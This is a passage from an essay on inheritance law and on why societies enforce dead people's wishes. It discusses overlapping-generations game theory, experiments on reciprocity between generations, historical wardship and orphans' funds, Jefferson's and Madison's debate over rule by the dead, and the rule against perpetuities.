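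Most of these theorems also concern players who are very patient or live very long. *Characterizing the Feasible PayoffSet of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023) holds patience and the length of overlap fixed, which is more realistic. But it works out only which results players could reach together, and not which of those results selfish players would keep to.

### What breaks the bargain

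The simple game has no end. If everybody knew that the people of 2090 would be the last, those people would have no successors to fear and would seize the estates they were meant to pass on. The people of 2060 would then know that their own wills were worthless, so they would seize too, and so would the people of 2030. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this result as the chainstore paradox. Repeating a game a known number of times, even a large number, can make no difference to how rational players behave.

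Uncertainty about the end does less damage. If there is a 90% chance that the practice of honouring wills will still exist in 2060, confidence is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 to the people of 2030, and they still honour wills. If the chance is 80%, it is worth 9.6, and they seize the estates. A widespread fear of revolution could undermine the bargain long before any revolution.

The bargain also requires people to know what their predecessors did. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on this knowledge can make the bargain fail. Suppose that in the simple game each generation can see only what the one just before it did. The people of 2060 know that the people of 2030 seized. But the people of 2090 will judge the people of 2060 only on what they do themselves, so if honouring benefits them, it does so whether or not the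 people of 2030 seized. The people of 2030 therefore go unpunished.

A longer memory only postpones the problem. If everyone can see the last five decisions, the oldest of the five will be invisible to the next generation, so nobody has a selfish reason to act on it. Once people ignore that decision, the same argument applies to the next oldest, and so on down to the most recent.

People can get round this by acting partly at random. Suppose each generation honours the wills of honest people but voids the wills of seizers five times out of six. Someone who seizes then gets 10 plus a one-in-six chance of 12, which is worth 12 in total, the same as she would get by honouring. Since she is indifferent, she is willing to let her choice depend on what her predecessors did. But Bhaskar showed that this arrangement fails if people's preferences differ even slightly in unpredictable ways. Someone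 with a slight taste for money will always seize, and someone with a slight dislike of trouble never will, whatever their predecessors did. In his model, only the outcome with no transfers survives. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when newcomers can see only recent history.

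Courts ease this problem by keeping records, and stories handed down within families are a poor substitute. *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) models players who care about their descendants. If everybody can see the whole past and no family dies out, the game works just like one among immortal players. If each player learns about the past only through a private message from his predecessor, much worse outcomes can also be stable. Some families may even get less than they could guarantee themselves by acting alone in a single round. Adding public messages does not remove these outcomes, because players can ignore the messages. Court records therefore help only if people trust and act on them.

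The simple game also treats everyone in power as one person, and Shubik warned that the number of people in each generation might matter. Suppose a thousand people each decide what happens to one estate, and each seizure makes everybody one-thousandth less confident about their own wills. A person who seizes an estate gains 10 and loses 0.012. All thousand have the same reason to seize, and if they all do, the practice of honoring wills collapses.

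The incentive would return if a judge who voided Margaret's will could expect a later judge to void her own, but English law does not treat a judge's will differently because of how she ruled on other people's. She also does not normally get to keep the property in dispute. Both the 10 and the 12 are therefore close to zero for her, and her reasons for following the law must have more to do with her job than with her own estate. The bargain describes a parliament better, since a statute abolishing wills would visibly change what every legislator could expect for her own will.

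Treating a generation as one person also hides the fact that most heirs are alive. If a court voids Margaret's will and divides the estate between her sons, Rosie and the hospice lose what Colin and Tom gain, and the living have the same house and savings as before. In the simple game, people who are not heirs gain the 10 at the expense of those who are. The living as a whole gain only when they set aside instructions that keep property from all of them, as with Shavell's perpetual memorial to a cat. A bargain between generations is therefore more relevant to very long trusts than to Tom's £130,000. But it is weak there too, because few living people want a perpetual memorial of their own enough to give up much to protect someone else's.

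Finally, some of the people who decide have nothing to leave, or do not care who gets it. Confidence that their own wills will be honoured is worth nothing to them, so however patient they are, the bargain gives them no reason to honour the wills of others. Kopczuk and Lupton's finding that about a quarter of retired single Americans showed no bequest motive suggests that such people are common. A voter without savings might still support wills because she hopes to inherit from an aunt, but this is an heir's motive and does not depend on how later generations will treat her.

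### The bargain in the laboratory

Offerman and his colleagues tested Hammond's expectation that people would find the cooperative outcome by themselves. They recruited 77 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and placed most of them in lines of 7 to 12 players. The first player in a line made no decision. Each later player chose between A, which was good for the player just before, and B, which was better for the chooser. After each choice, the line had a 90% chance of continuing.

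A player who chose A earned 50 guilders if the next player also chose A, and 15 if the next player chose B. A player who chose B earned 70 if the next player chose A, and 30 if the next player also chose B. These payments have the same structure as the table for the wills game, with A in place of honouring and B in place of seizing. Players could see every earlier choice in their line, so none of Bhaskar's problems arose. Before playing, they also wrote down what they would do after every possible sequence of earlier choices.

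Only 5 of 31 choices (16%) were cooperative. Of the 39 people who wrote strategies, 28 always chose B and only 2 made their choice depend on earlier players in a way that rewarded cooperation.

The experimenters then advised another 38 people to choose A if everyone before them had done so and B otherwise, and explained why this was in everyone's interest. Participants in the first group had suggested this advice. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices, or 37%, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Twenty of the 38 now wrote strategies that punished or rewarded earlier players, while 16 still always chose B.

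Those 16 were enough to break the bargain. The experimenters used a computer to arrange the written strategies in random order a million times. With the recommendation, cooperation started at 37% and fell to 7% later in the sequence, below the roughly 18% that the strategies produced without it. Cooperation fell because one unconditional defector set off the grim trigger for everyone who came after.

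Gentler rules still produced little cooperation. When the experimenters replaced the recommended strategy in the simulation with tit-for-tat, cooperation still fell to 9%. With defector-detector it averaged 23%, assuming that as many people would have followed such a complicated rule. Even then, a player who used the rule earned slightly less on average than one who always chose B (34.4 guilders against 36.0) and took a larger risk. Two participants had invented rules of this type without help, so ordinary people can think of them, but it was rare.

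Five times in the second group, a player who had adopted the recommended strategy cooperated when the strategy required punishment. These players may have been acting out of kindness, or they may have realized only then how harsh the rule was.

These results count against the idea that people naturally understand and keep a bargain between generations, but they do not show that people are always selfish towards other generations. In *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), even experienced players made fairly large voluntary transfers. But the size of the transfers hardly depended on whether later players could see what earlier ones had done, and there were only weak signs that anyone rewarded or punished past behaviour. Generosity of this kind could support wills without the bargain that the theory relies on.

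The bargain may also be fragile. *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997) found that people gradually withdrew from transfers between generations once they could save for themselves. Wealthy owners can similarly make gifts while they are alive, which leaves them with less reason to care whether anybody honours wills.

The psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni found a different form of reciprocity in *A Golden Rule over Time* (2002). Her participants tended to leave more for the next group if the previous group had left more for them. This could encourage a woman who inherited a house from her mother to leave one in turn, but it gives her no particular reason to leave it to the person her mother would have chosen. Nor does it punish a generation that seizes what the dead meant for others, because those who come after pass the bad treatment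 on to their own successors.

None of these experiments involved a will, or a third person like Rosie who would lose the property if somebody broke the will. In the Dutch experiments, players whose successors let them down were still there to collect a smaller payment at the end of the session. A closer test would pay people for how confident they felt about their instructions, then send them home before anyone else decided whether to carry out those instructions.

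## How heirs without power are protected, and when protection fails

Most heirs can protect their own interests. Tom is an adult with a solicitor, and if Joan withholds his £130,000, he can sue her much as he would sue a customer for an unpaid bill. A judge who orders Joan to pay him also carries out Margaret's wishes, so an ordinary case like his does not show whether the judge is protecting Tom or Margaret. It is easier to tell when a testator wanted something that no living heir wants, or when the heirs would all rather ignore the will.

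### Wills with no heir behind them

Louise Johnson of St Louis wanted her executor to demolish her house, sell the land and add the proceeds to her estate, but a Missouri court blocked the demolition in 1975. StudyBuddy Pro's *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co*, a summary for law students, puts the value of the house at $40,000 and the amount left after demolition at $650. Her heirs stood to lose more than $39,000, but it was the neighbours who sued. In the majority opinion, published on Justia, the judges called any gain to the heirs incidental because the judges were protecting the neighbours and the public. A dissenting judge, in Cetient's *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co., NA*, objected that the heirs had never protested and that the majority was guessing at Johnson's reasons.

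Other courts have sided with the owner. In 1998 a New York court supported a demolition that Anna Beck had ordered in her will, partly because she had relied on agreements with the city when she wrote the will. The opinion, on Counsel Stack, cites an Ohio case in which the owner wanted a beloved house destroyed for purely sentimental reasons, and the court did not consider this contrary to public policy. The heirs' interests can hardly explain an order to destroy part of the estate, so judges who uphold one are either giving weight to the dead owner's wishes or reassuring living owners that their own instructions will count.

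Trusts for pets are weaker. Suppose Margaret had left Joan £5,000 to look after her spaniel. English judges have long let willing trustees carry out such gifts, and in 1889 one upheld a fund of £750 a year for a dead man's horses and hounds. But a judge could not force Joan to spend the money on the spaniel, because the spaniel cannot sue. At most, whoever is due to receive the leftover money could stop Joan from spending it on herself.

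American legislators solved this problem by giving someone the right to sue on the animal's behalf. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a testator can name a person to enforce a trust for an animal, and a court can appoint someone if the testator did not. Courts can also reduce a fund that is larger than the animal needs. In 2008 a New York judge, applying a similar state law, cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

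Living heirs can also defeat a will by agreeing to ignore it. Bennardo (2025), in *Administrability over Testamentary Freedom of Disposition*, describes a testator who leaves one child everything and the other nothing. Even if the disinherited child has no chance of winning in court, the two can agree to split the estate equally, and American judges generally welcome such agreements. Bennardo thinks a testator could not forbid them. A trusted executor may also soften a testator's instructions. US senator Joe Lieberman, as executor of his uncle's will, did not strictly enforce its religious restriction, and said his uncle had known what he would do.

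If Tom wants to share his £130,000 with Colin, nobody will stop him for Margaret's sake. But the brothers could not give away Rosie's share without a judge's approval, because she is too young to agree. Here courts protect the heir more firmly than the testator, except under the stricter American rule on delayed trusts.

### Who speaks for those who cannot

The trustee's duty of loyalty is useful to Rosie partly because she doesn't have to prove that Mr Shah meant to cheat her. A strict version goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The child could not have had the new lease anyway, but the Lord Chancellor still made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits. He reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, very few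 leases would be renewed for children.

Mr Shah's fees come out of Rosie's fund, usually under a clause in the will that lets him charge for his work. A court can order him to produce accounts or replace him, and his professional regulator can discipline him. But judges do not inspect trusts on their own initiative, so an adult has to notice that something is wrong. The law partly makes up for this by starting the time limit for most claims only when a child turns 18, so Rosie could sue at 20 over something Mr Shah did when she was seven.

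In an English lawsuit, the adult who acts for a child is called a litigation friend, and is often a parent. If Colin were challenging Margaret's will, Rosie's mother could act for Rosie but he could not, because he would gain £135,000 if the will failed and Rosie would lose £130,000. Litigation friends are usually unpaid. One who starts a case for a child normally has to promise to pay any costs the child is ordered to pay, but may be able to recover them from the child's money. If no relative will serve, the court can turn to the Official Solicitor, a public official who generally wants the legal costs covered first. The judge can remove a litigation friend, and must approve any settlement of the child's claim.

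People who have not been born need someone to act for them too. If a family wants to change a trust that may benefit unborn grandchildren, an English judge decides whether to consent on the grandchildren's behalf. A barrister usually argues their side at the trust's expense. In 1968 the Weston family, which had recently moved to Jersey, wanted to move its trusts there to avoid a large tax bill. Lord Denning and his colleagues refused, although the adults agreed and the children would have been richer. He thought a stable upbringing in England might be worth more to them than the tax saved. In similar American cases the court often appoints a guardian *ad litem*, a representative for that case only. The court approves the guardian's fee, and the trust normally pays it.

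Charitable trusts may have no particular beneficiary. The hospice can sue for its £10,000, but if Margaret had left the money to plant trees along a public lane, no passer-by could sue. In England the Attorney General, a government minister, can act, and so can the Charity Commission, a regulator with powers to investigate and remove trustees. Taxpayers fund both and Parliament oversees them, and a tribunal hears appeals against many of the Commission's decisions. The Commission has well over 150,000 charities on its register, so it would probably not notice if nobody planted Margaret's trees.

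Public officials also answer to people other than the beneficiaries. In 2002 the trustees of a Pennsylvania charity that supported a school for poor children tried to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, to make the charity less dependent on a single business. Workers and residents of the company's home town feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general was running for governor, and the townspeople, unlike the pupils, could vote for him. He obtained a court order blocking the sale, which may have been the right decision.

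### Rules that stronger people also need

All these arrangements depend on people being willing to maintain the courts, including people who would gain by robbing Rosie. One explanation is that even people far more powerful than Rosie want the same rules to protect them. Companies, pension funds and rich families also hold property through trustees and written records. If a judge let Mr Shah keep Rosie's money because she was too weak to stop him, a pensioner would reasonably wonder whether her own trustees might do the same.

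The Uniform Trust Code uses a similar idea. It lets a living person represent an unborn one in court if their interests are nearly identical and do not conflict. This is cheap and often sensible, since a grandson who fights for his own share also fights for the shares of grandchildren not yet born. This protection fails when he can make a deal that benefits only himself, which is why the code excludes conflicts of interest.

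The wider argument has the same weakness. Powerful people will protect Rosie's claim if they cannot attack it without endangering their own. But they can sometimes write an exception that applies to children, foreigners or a religious minority and leaves everybody else's property safe. So the argument works best when such an exception would be hard to write, or when it might one day apply to the people writing it.

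Bennardo argues instead that inheritance law mainly serves to produce an orderly system that officials can run, and that lawmakers permit testamentary freedom because it adds little work. If the law chose every heir, the heirs would be identified differently, but someone would still have to find the dead person's property, take control of it and transfer it.

He supports this with cases in which convenience seems to take priority over the testator's wishes. When someone dies without a will, American courts apply a fixed formula and refuse to hear even excellent evidence of what she wanted. Testators can nominate an executor, but the court can reject the nominee as "unsuitable" or require a bond, a financial guarantee against losses, even if the will says none is needed. Courts also encourage heirs to settle, although a settlement may divide the estate in proportions the testator could not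 have intended.

One of Bennardo's examples, however, suggests that judges care whether a will is genuine. A no-contest clause says that anyone who challenges the will loses their inheritance. Most American states will not enforce such a clause against an heir who had good grounds for the challenge, and Florida will not enforce one at all. Bennardo accepts that enforcing these clauses would mean fewer lawsuits, so a court that cared chiefly about easy administration would enforce them.

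Settlements are also weaker evidence than Bennardo suggests, because Tom could take his money and give half to Colin anyway. Bennardo concedes that his claim may come close to the truism that no law achieves anything unless it can function. The claim helps explain why a court deals with Margaret's house at all, since buyers and lenders need to know who owns it. It explains less well why the court finds someone to represent a six-year-old, although a buyer has some reason to want the child's claim settled before she is old enough to sue.

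### The king's wards

English kings had an exception of this kind for centuries. A landowner who held by knight service owed his lord military service, which a child could not perform. If he died leaving a child as heir, the lord had a right called wardship, which let him take the income from the land until the child came of age, take custody of the child and choose whom the child married. Bottomley (2023) explains in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution* that wardship largely lapsed once kings began to pay their armies in cash, but Henry VII vigorously revived it.

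From 1540 the Court of Wards managed the king's rights. It almost always sold custody of the child, usually to a courtier or royal favourite, and often sold the income from the child's land as well. The income from at least a third of the estate, by value, could normally be sold in this way. A girl could lose more, because the buyer chose her husband, who took her property when they married. Unless her relatives could afford to buy back custody, the family might lose the land for good.

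Other lords gained from wardship over their tenants' children but risked the same treatment for their own. The king was the only person in England with nothing to lose from the rule, because he was "always lord and never tenant", a legal historian's remark that Bell quotes in *An Introduction to the History and Records of the Court of Wards*. He also had great influence over the judges who applied the rule.

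By the early sixteenth century, landowners were avoiding wardship through the same transfers to friends that got around the ban on leaving land by will, because the land did not pass directly to the child at death. Henry VIII asked Parliament to limit the practice to two-thirds of an estate. When the Commons refused, he warned them that he would "search out the extremity of the law". The next prominent landowner to die with an underage heir was Lord Dacre. According to Bottomley, the king's ministers had decided before the official inquiry into Dacre's lands that the jury would find his will void. The judges who heard the appeal, including the king's chief minister, Thomas Cromwell, at first divided five to five, and the Lord Chancellor broke the deadlock in the king's favour.

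Adult heirs were still safe from wardship, as were children whose families held all their land by socage, the tenure free of military service. Charities were spared too, because they never died and left an heir. Hospitals could no more fight the king than orphans could, but attacking them was embarrassing. When Sir John Townsend paid the Crown £8,000 for a licence to extract money from hospitals accused of concealing royal land, Members of Parliament vilified him, and the licence was withdrawn.

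Wardship also hurt people who had the power to oppose it. A child who inherited land held by knight service could become a ward, and Bottomley found that the Crown sold such land for about 10% less than socage land. Living owners therefore bore part of a loss that otherwise fell on orphans, and many of those owners had votes or seats in Parliament.

In 1610 James I offered to give up the Court of Wards in return for £200,000 a year, but the negotiations failed. Parliament abolished the court in 1646, towards the end of the first civil war with Charles I. After the monarchy returned, the *Tenures Abolition Act 1660* confirmed the abolition and gave the Crown other revenue in exchange, mostly from the excise, a tax on drinks such as beer. Landowners had therefore protected their heirs partly at the expense of people who owned no land. It helped that the king was giving up little, because officials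 and the buyers of wardships had taken most of the proceeds.

The Act also let a father name a guardian in his will for any child under 21, provided the guardian was not a Catholic who refused to attend Anglican services. The guardian could sue anyone who took the child away, and had to use the damages for the child's benefit. Testamentary freedom thus became a way to protect children, although the Act did not give mothers the same power.

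### The City of London's orphans

London's merchants ran a more respectable system. When a freeman, a citizen who belonged to one of the City's trade companies, died leaving children under 21, custom reserved a third of his estate for them. *Women in London's Court of Orphans, 1660-1720* (Ayres, 2023) describes how the mayor and aldermen acted as guardians to these children, whom the City called orphans even if their mothers were alive. Their court required a full inventory of the estate. It also used fixed scales to limit the cost of the funeral, the court's fees and what a guardian could deduct for a child's keep, according to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives.

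An executor or guardian could then borrow the children's money after signing a bond, as The London Archives' *Court of Orphans* describes, or deposit it with the City's treasury to earn interest. A private borrower who failed to pay could be sued on the bond. When the City was the borrower, no independent court oversaw it, because the aldermen ran both the court and the government that was spending the deposits.

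For a long time the City of London paid what it owed. Sussman, Coffman and Stephenson (2020), in *Financing the Rebuilding of the City of London after the Great Fire*, show that it cut its debt to orphans by 40% between 1649 and 1659. After the fire of 1666 it borrowed heavily to rebuild, and Parliament gave it a tax on coal to help. The king stopped paying many of his creditors in 1672, and the City was soon borrowing at interest rates two to four percentage points lower than his. Its finances were poorly run, but it could borrow at these rates because it had always repaid.

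This reputation was valuable, which gave the City a reason to treat its depositors well. But it also let the City keep borrowing when it should have stopped. From 1672 its interest payments exceeded its revenue, so it had to borrow to pay interest, using some orphans' deposits to pay interest to others. It suspended payments in 1683, while the king was attacking its charter in court. Sussman and colleagues found no rush of withdrawals beforehand, which suggests that even adult lenders did not see the default coming.

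Orphans were especially exposed because they could not withdraw their money. Ordinary loans to the City often ran for six months at a time, though many lenders left their money in for years. Orphans' deposits lasted 14 years on average, and the child had no say in where the money went. A borrower's need for credit protects lenders who can refuse to lend again, but orphans did not have that choice.

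Elizabeth Maund was a baby when her father died in 1660. By February 1694 she was a widow in her mid-thirties, and her inheritance was still stuck in the City's treasury. She told the aldermen that she could not afford clothes for her son to start an apprenticeship, and Ayres reports that they gave her 40 shillings as charity.

By then the City owed £747,000, about two-thirds of it to orphans, according to History of Parliament's *London Orphans' Debt 1685-95*. The orphans had organised petitions and found allies, including speculators who had bought orphans' claims at a discount and wanted to be paid in full. The dispute became a small party battle, with the Tories backing the orphans and the Whigs backing the City. Other creditors asked Parliament to treat them as orphans too. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* records that the executor of a woman who had lent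 the City £2,000 of her children's money asked for the children to be included, and that the Commons agreed.

A failed bill of 1693 would have capped the City's running costs at £10,000 a year and made it use the rest of its income to repay the debt. The Act that passed in 1694 was much more favourable to the City, which had to pay about £30,000 a year into a fund that would give creditors 4% interest forever. Interest on the £747,000 debt came to £29,880 a year, so almost nothing was left to repay the principal. An orphan owed £300 would get £12 a year. She could sell that income, but a buyer who wanted a 6% return would pay her only £200.

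The Commons planned to raise much of the money from taxes on coal and wine, so Londoners who had never handled an orphan's inheritance helped to repay it. The City avoided selling large amounts of property. It had given the Speaker of the House, Sir John Trevor, 1,000 guineas for helping the Act through, and he was expelled when the payment became known in 1695. The *Orphans, London Act 1694* did require officials who handled the new fund to provide guarantees of honest conduct. Families had meanwhile learned not to rely on the City's treasury, and the Court of Orphans declined.

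The aldermen were freemen, so their own children could have become City orphans, and the City's treasurer had personally lent £2,600 to the rebuilding fund. Sharing the orphans' risk was not enough to make these men careful, because each could hope to be repaid before the money ran out, and none wanted to be the one who raised taxes or stopped the rebuilding.

### Prayers for the dead

The clearest case of property kept for the dead themselves is the chantry of medieval England, and it ended badly. A rich person could leave land to pay a priest to say mass for her soul, often for ever, hoping to shorten her time in purgatory. By their own beliefs, founders had far more at stake than Margaret has in her house.

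In 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries and gave their property to the Crown. Christianity Today's *Destroying Monasteries* gives the traditional count of 2,374 chantries, 90 colleges and 110 almshouses, which is almost certainly too low. The government needed money for wars against France and Scotland, and its Protestant members also rejected the belief that prayers could help the dead. Officials moved quickly and, according to Hungerford Virtual Museum's *Chantries*, had surveyed the two chantries in that small town by early 1548.

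Henry VIII died in January 1547, before Parliament passed the Act. In his will he asked for daily masses at his tomb for as long as the world lasted, but within a few years his son's government abolished the mass altogether. Neither his power as king nor any bargain between generations protected his wishes after his death.

The Crown treated the living better, paying pensions to the priests who lost their posts and keeping many of the schools they had taught in. Members of Parliament for Lynn and Coventry objected because the bill also threatened their towns' guild property, and the government promised to give the guild lands back if they dropped their opposition. Ordinary heirs were not affected, since the Act took land set aside for religious purposes, not family inheritances. People who bought the land from the Crown came to defend the new arrangement. Buying it was a risk, though, because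 the Crown sold such land subject to knight service, and a buyer who died young might leave his son a royal ward.

This episode shows that a founder's instructions had little force once the people in power no longer shared the belief behind them. It does not show that the living knowingly sacrificed the interests of the dead for cash, because Protestants who thought purgatory was a fiction believed that the masses had never helped anyone. English courts went on treating gifts for masses as void until 1919, when the House of Lords upheld one in *Bourne v Keane*.

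### Whose bargaining power mattered

These disasters are well known, so they make inheritance look less secure than it usually was. Many guardians in the same centuries handed over what they owed, but historians have had less reason to write about them. The disasters still show when courts fail. Each time, whoever took the property was also the guardian, the judge or the lawmaker. A court can easily rule against a dishonest trustee, because the judge gains nothing by helping him. But the Court of Wards raised money for the king, and the Court of Orphans belonged to a city that was spending the orphans' deposits.

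Heirs' own bargaining power explains very little about whether they are protected. An infant landowner was as helpless in 1661 as in 1639, but far safer from the king, because adults who stood to lose from the same rule had gained power. Landowners ended wardship after a civil war and replaced the Crown's lost revenue with another tax. London's orphans waited eleven years for a settlement, which they got with help from a political party and from speculators who owned some of the same debt. Hardly anyone except the priests depended for income on the prayers that chantry founders had endowed, and the Crown could pension the priests off.

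The need for credit gave heirs only limited protection. It probably kept the City honest towards its orphans for decades, but it did nothing for the king's wards, whose families he did not need as lenders. It also failed the City's orphans when they needed it most, since a borrower who can no longer pay has little reputation left to protect. Allies were more reliable when they could not recover their own money without rescuing the orphans too. The creditors who asked Parliament to count them as orphans in 1694 understood that this alliance also helped them, because Parliament would more readily vote for a child's claim than a speculator's.

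## Time limits on the control of property by the dead

Most legal systems deal with plans like Henry VIII's perpetual masses less abruptly than his son's government did. They let an owner control property for a while after her death, and then a living person takes it, free of her instructions. If courts enforced wills purely for the sake of the dead, it would be hard to explain why they stop after about a century.

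### The earth belongs to the living

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written from Paris in September 1789, early in the French Revolution, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces while they live. Like Blackstone, he thought that heirs take a dead man's land under society's rules and not by natural right.

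Jefferson applied the same reasoning to whole generations. He argued that if a man could charge his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought a nation had no right to do this either.

He then worked out how long a generation lasts. From a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. He also thought that each generation could cancel perpetual gifts to churches, hospitals and colleges, and that compensating the holders was a matter of generosity. Margaret's trust for Rosie, which runs from age 6 to 25, would just fit within his limit.

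In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacked the politician Edmund Burke, who had cited a declaration in which an earlier Parliament bound the English people to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He pointed out that English law did not let even a parent control a child past the age of 21.

Paine was writing about political power, and Lam extends his argument to property. Lam imagines a law that lets people write a perpetual vote into their wills, which would keep supporting a party or cause in every election. The dead would not have to live under the governments they chose and could never learn anything new. If the population were steady and each person voted for 60 years while alive, there would be as many dead voters as living ones after 60 years under this law, and three times as many after 180.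 Hardly anyone would accept such a law, and Lam sees no good reason to treat money differently.

But a vote, unlike a bequest, is a share of power over everyone, and a dead woman's vote would dilute the votes of people who had never dealt with her. Margaret's £130,000 was hers to spend, and nobody else had a claim to it while she was alive. Lam replies that people can also promise and trade votes on conditions, as senators do when they support each other's bills. However, a citizen cannot permanently transfer her vote to someone else, as people routinely do with money. The comparison is therefore a weak objection to a simple bequest, after which Tom makes all the decisions. It is a much stronger objection to a perpetual trust, where the founder's instructions continue to limit the choices of living people.

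Lam also says that the law already prevents founders from controlling their businesses after death, so a founder could not, for example, require a factory to stay in their home town. This seems overstated, because a founder can leave a controlling stake to a trust with instructions. Milton Hershey, one of Lam's examples, did something similar with his chocolate company.

### Whether the power of repeal is enough

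An obvious reply to all three men is that courts enforce old trusts only because living legislators leave the law of trusts in place. Paine accepted that old laws can bind the living, since a law stays in force only while nobody repeals it, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". He objected to the declaration Burke cited because it claimed to rule out repeal, and nobody claims that trust law cannot be repealed.

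Jefferson had already considered this reply, and wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent". He argued that the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. He thought a law that expires unless renewed was much easier to control than one that has to be repealed.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison replied that making laws expire regularly would be worse. If every law lapsed on a known date, most property rights would lapse too. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to keep the old distribution would fight those who wanted a new one. He preferred to infer consent to existing laws from the absence of objections.

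Madison also argued that the living receive improvements made by the dead as well as what nature provides. He thought the living could meet their obligation for these improvements only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. He added that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits.

A legislature can put an end date on private trusts without putting the country's whole property law up for renewal every 19 years, which he was right to oppose. When Mr Shah hands Rosie her money at 25, her rights to it get stronger. The argument from improvements also supports less control than it seems to. It might justify giving a dead builder some say over his house, but after a century most of a trust's value may come from the work of people born after the founder died.

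Repeal is also a poor remedy for the people whom a trust binds. A great-grandson who cannot sell the family shares is one voter among millions, while the banks that manage such trusts monitor trust law closely. Legislatures do sometimes act, though Virginia was in the middle of a revolution when it passed Jefferson's 1776 bill abolishing the form of inheritance called the entail.

### Entails and the Duke of Norfolk's sons

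An entail, or fee tail, was a grant of land to someone "and the heirs of his body". A statute of 1285 made English courts enforce these grants for the benefit of later heirs. The land typically passed to the eldest son, then to his eldest son, and so on. Each holder could live on it and collect the rents, but he could not leave it by will, and anyone who bought it from him would lose it when he died. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Bennet's house is entailed, so it will go to a distant cousin instead of his five daughters.

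By the 1470s lawyers could break an entail with a lawsuit called the common recovery. The landholder arranged for a friend to sue him for the land, then told the court that a third man had guaranteed his title. The third man accepted responsibility and then failed to defend the case. The court gave the land to the friend and ordered the third man to compensate the heirs with land of equal value, but the lawyers had deliberately picked someone who owned no land. The friend could then return the land free of the entail. Judges knew that these cases were shams and allowed them anyway. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) treats such devices as earlier solutions to a problem that perpetual trusts have brought back.

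Landed families still found a way to keep their estates together, called the "strict settlement". Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, an outline for a legal history course, explains how it worked. A father held the land only for his lifetime, and his eldest son would inherit it under an entail. When the son turned 21, they could break the entail together. The son usually wanted money to enjoy himself in London. His father agreed to give it to him if he accepted a new settlement, which gave him only a life interest and entailed the land on the son's own unborn son. Many families did this generation after generation. The founder's plan therefore lasted only as long as each new father wanted to continue it.

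Lawyers also looked for arrangements that a recovery could not break, and one of these led to the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* (1682). In 1647 the Earl of Arundel had divided his property to suit his sons' circumstances. Thomas, the eldest, was mentally incapacitated and unlikely to marry, so the second son, Henry, could expect to succeed him as earl. Arundel put the barony of Greystoke in trust for Henry for up to 200 years. But if Thomas died childless in Henry's lifetime and the earldom came to Henry, Greystoke was to go to a younger son, Charles.

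Thomas died without children in 1677. Henry, by then Duke of Norfolk, used a common recovery and had the trustees' interest transferred to himself so that he could keep Greystoke as well, and Charles sued.

In *The Arguments Of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*, Nottingham said that people who tie up property for ever "fight against God", because they claim a stability that human affairs do not have. But he decided for Charles. The event that gave Charles the land had to happen within Henry's lifetime or not at all, so there was no danger of a perpetuity. Nottingham thought it absurd to stop a man providing for contingencies in his own family that were within his immediate view. He also asked himself where he would stop and, according to the Ames Foundation, answered wherever "any visible Inconvenience doth appear".

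The common-law judges advising Nottingham had disagreed with him. His successor reversed the decision, and the House of Lords restored it in 1685. The ruling's immediate effect was to enforce a dead father's instructions against a duke, although lawyers remember the case as the origin of the limit on dead-hand control.

### How the rule works

Over the next century and a half, judges turned Nottingham's vague test into a precise one. Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift that depends on a future event is valid only if it is certain from the start that it will vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. A gift vests when its recipient is known and no condition remains to be met. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that this period is long enough to cover the lives of everyone the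 owner might have known, plus the childhood of the next generation.

Law teachers explain the rule with gifts such as "to the first child of A to reach 25". Let A be Colin, and suppose that Margaret died in 2026 and left £50,000 on those terms. Colin is alive, and his only child, Rosie, is six. She will probably take the money in 2045. But a judge applying the traditional rule has to consider what else could happen:

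1. Colin has a son, Sam, in 2028. Sam was not alive when Margaret died, so his life cannot be used to measure the period.
2. Colin and Rosie both die in 2029. The 21 years begin then and run out in 2050.
3. Sam turns 25 in 2053, three years too late.

Because this could happen, however unlikely it is, the gift is void from the start, and the £50,000 goes to whoever takes the rest of the estate. The gift would be void even if Rosie were 24 and due to qualify next month. Judges even assumed that a woman of 85 could have another child.

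If Margaret had written 21 instead of 25, the gift would have been valid, because any child of Colin's must reach 21 within 21 years of his death, allowing for a pregnancy. It would also have been valid if Colin had died before Margaret, since all his children would then have been alive, or at least conceived, when the will took effect.

Most reforms replaced this guessing with "wait and see". Under a uniform American statute of 1986, a gift that fails the traditional test is still valid if it actually vests within 90 years. Under that rule, Sam would get his money in 2053.

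The rule limits when interests vest, and does not directly limit how long a trust lasts. Rosie's £130,000 vested on the day Margaret died, because it was already hers with no condition to meet. The rule therefore does not limit how long Mr Shah holds it. Margaret could also have left a field in trust for Rosie for life and then for the hospice. The hospice's interest would have vested at once, even though it might not have received the field for 80 years.

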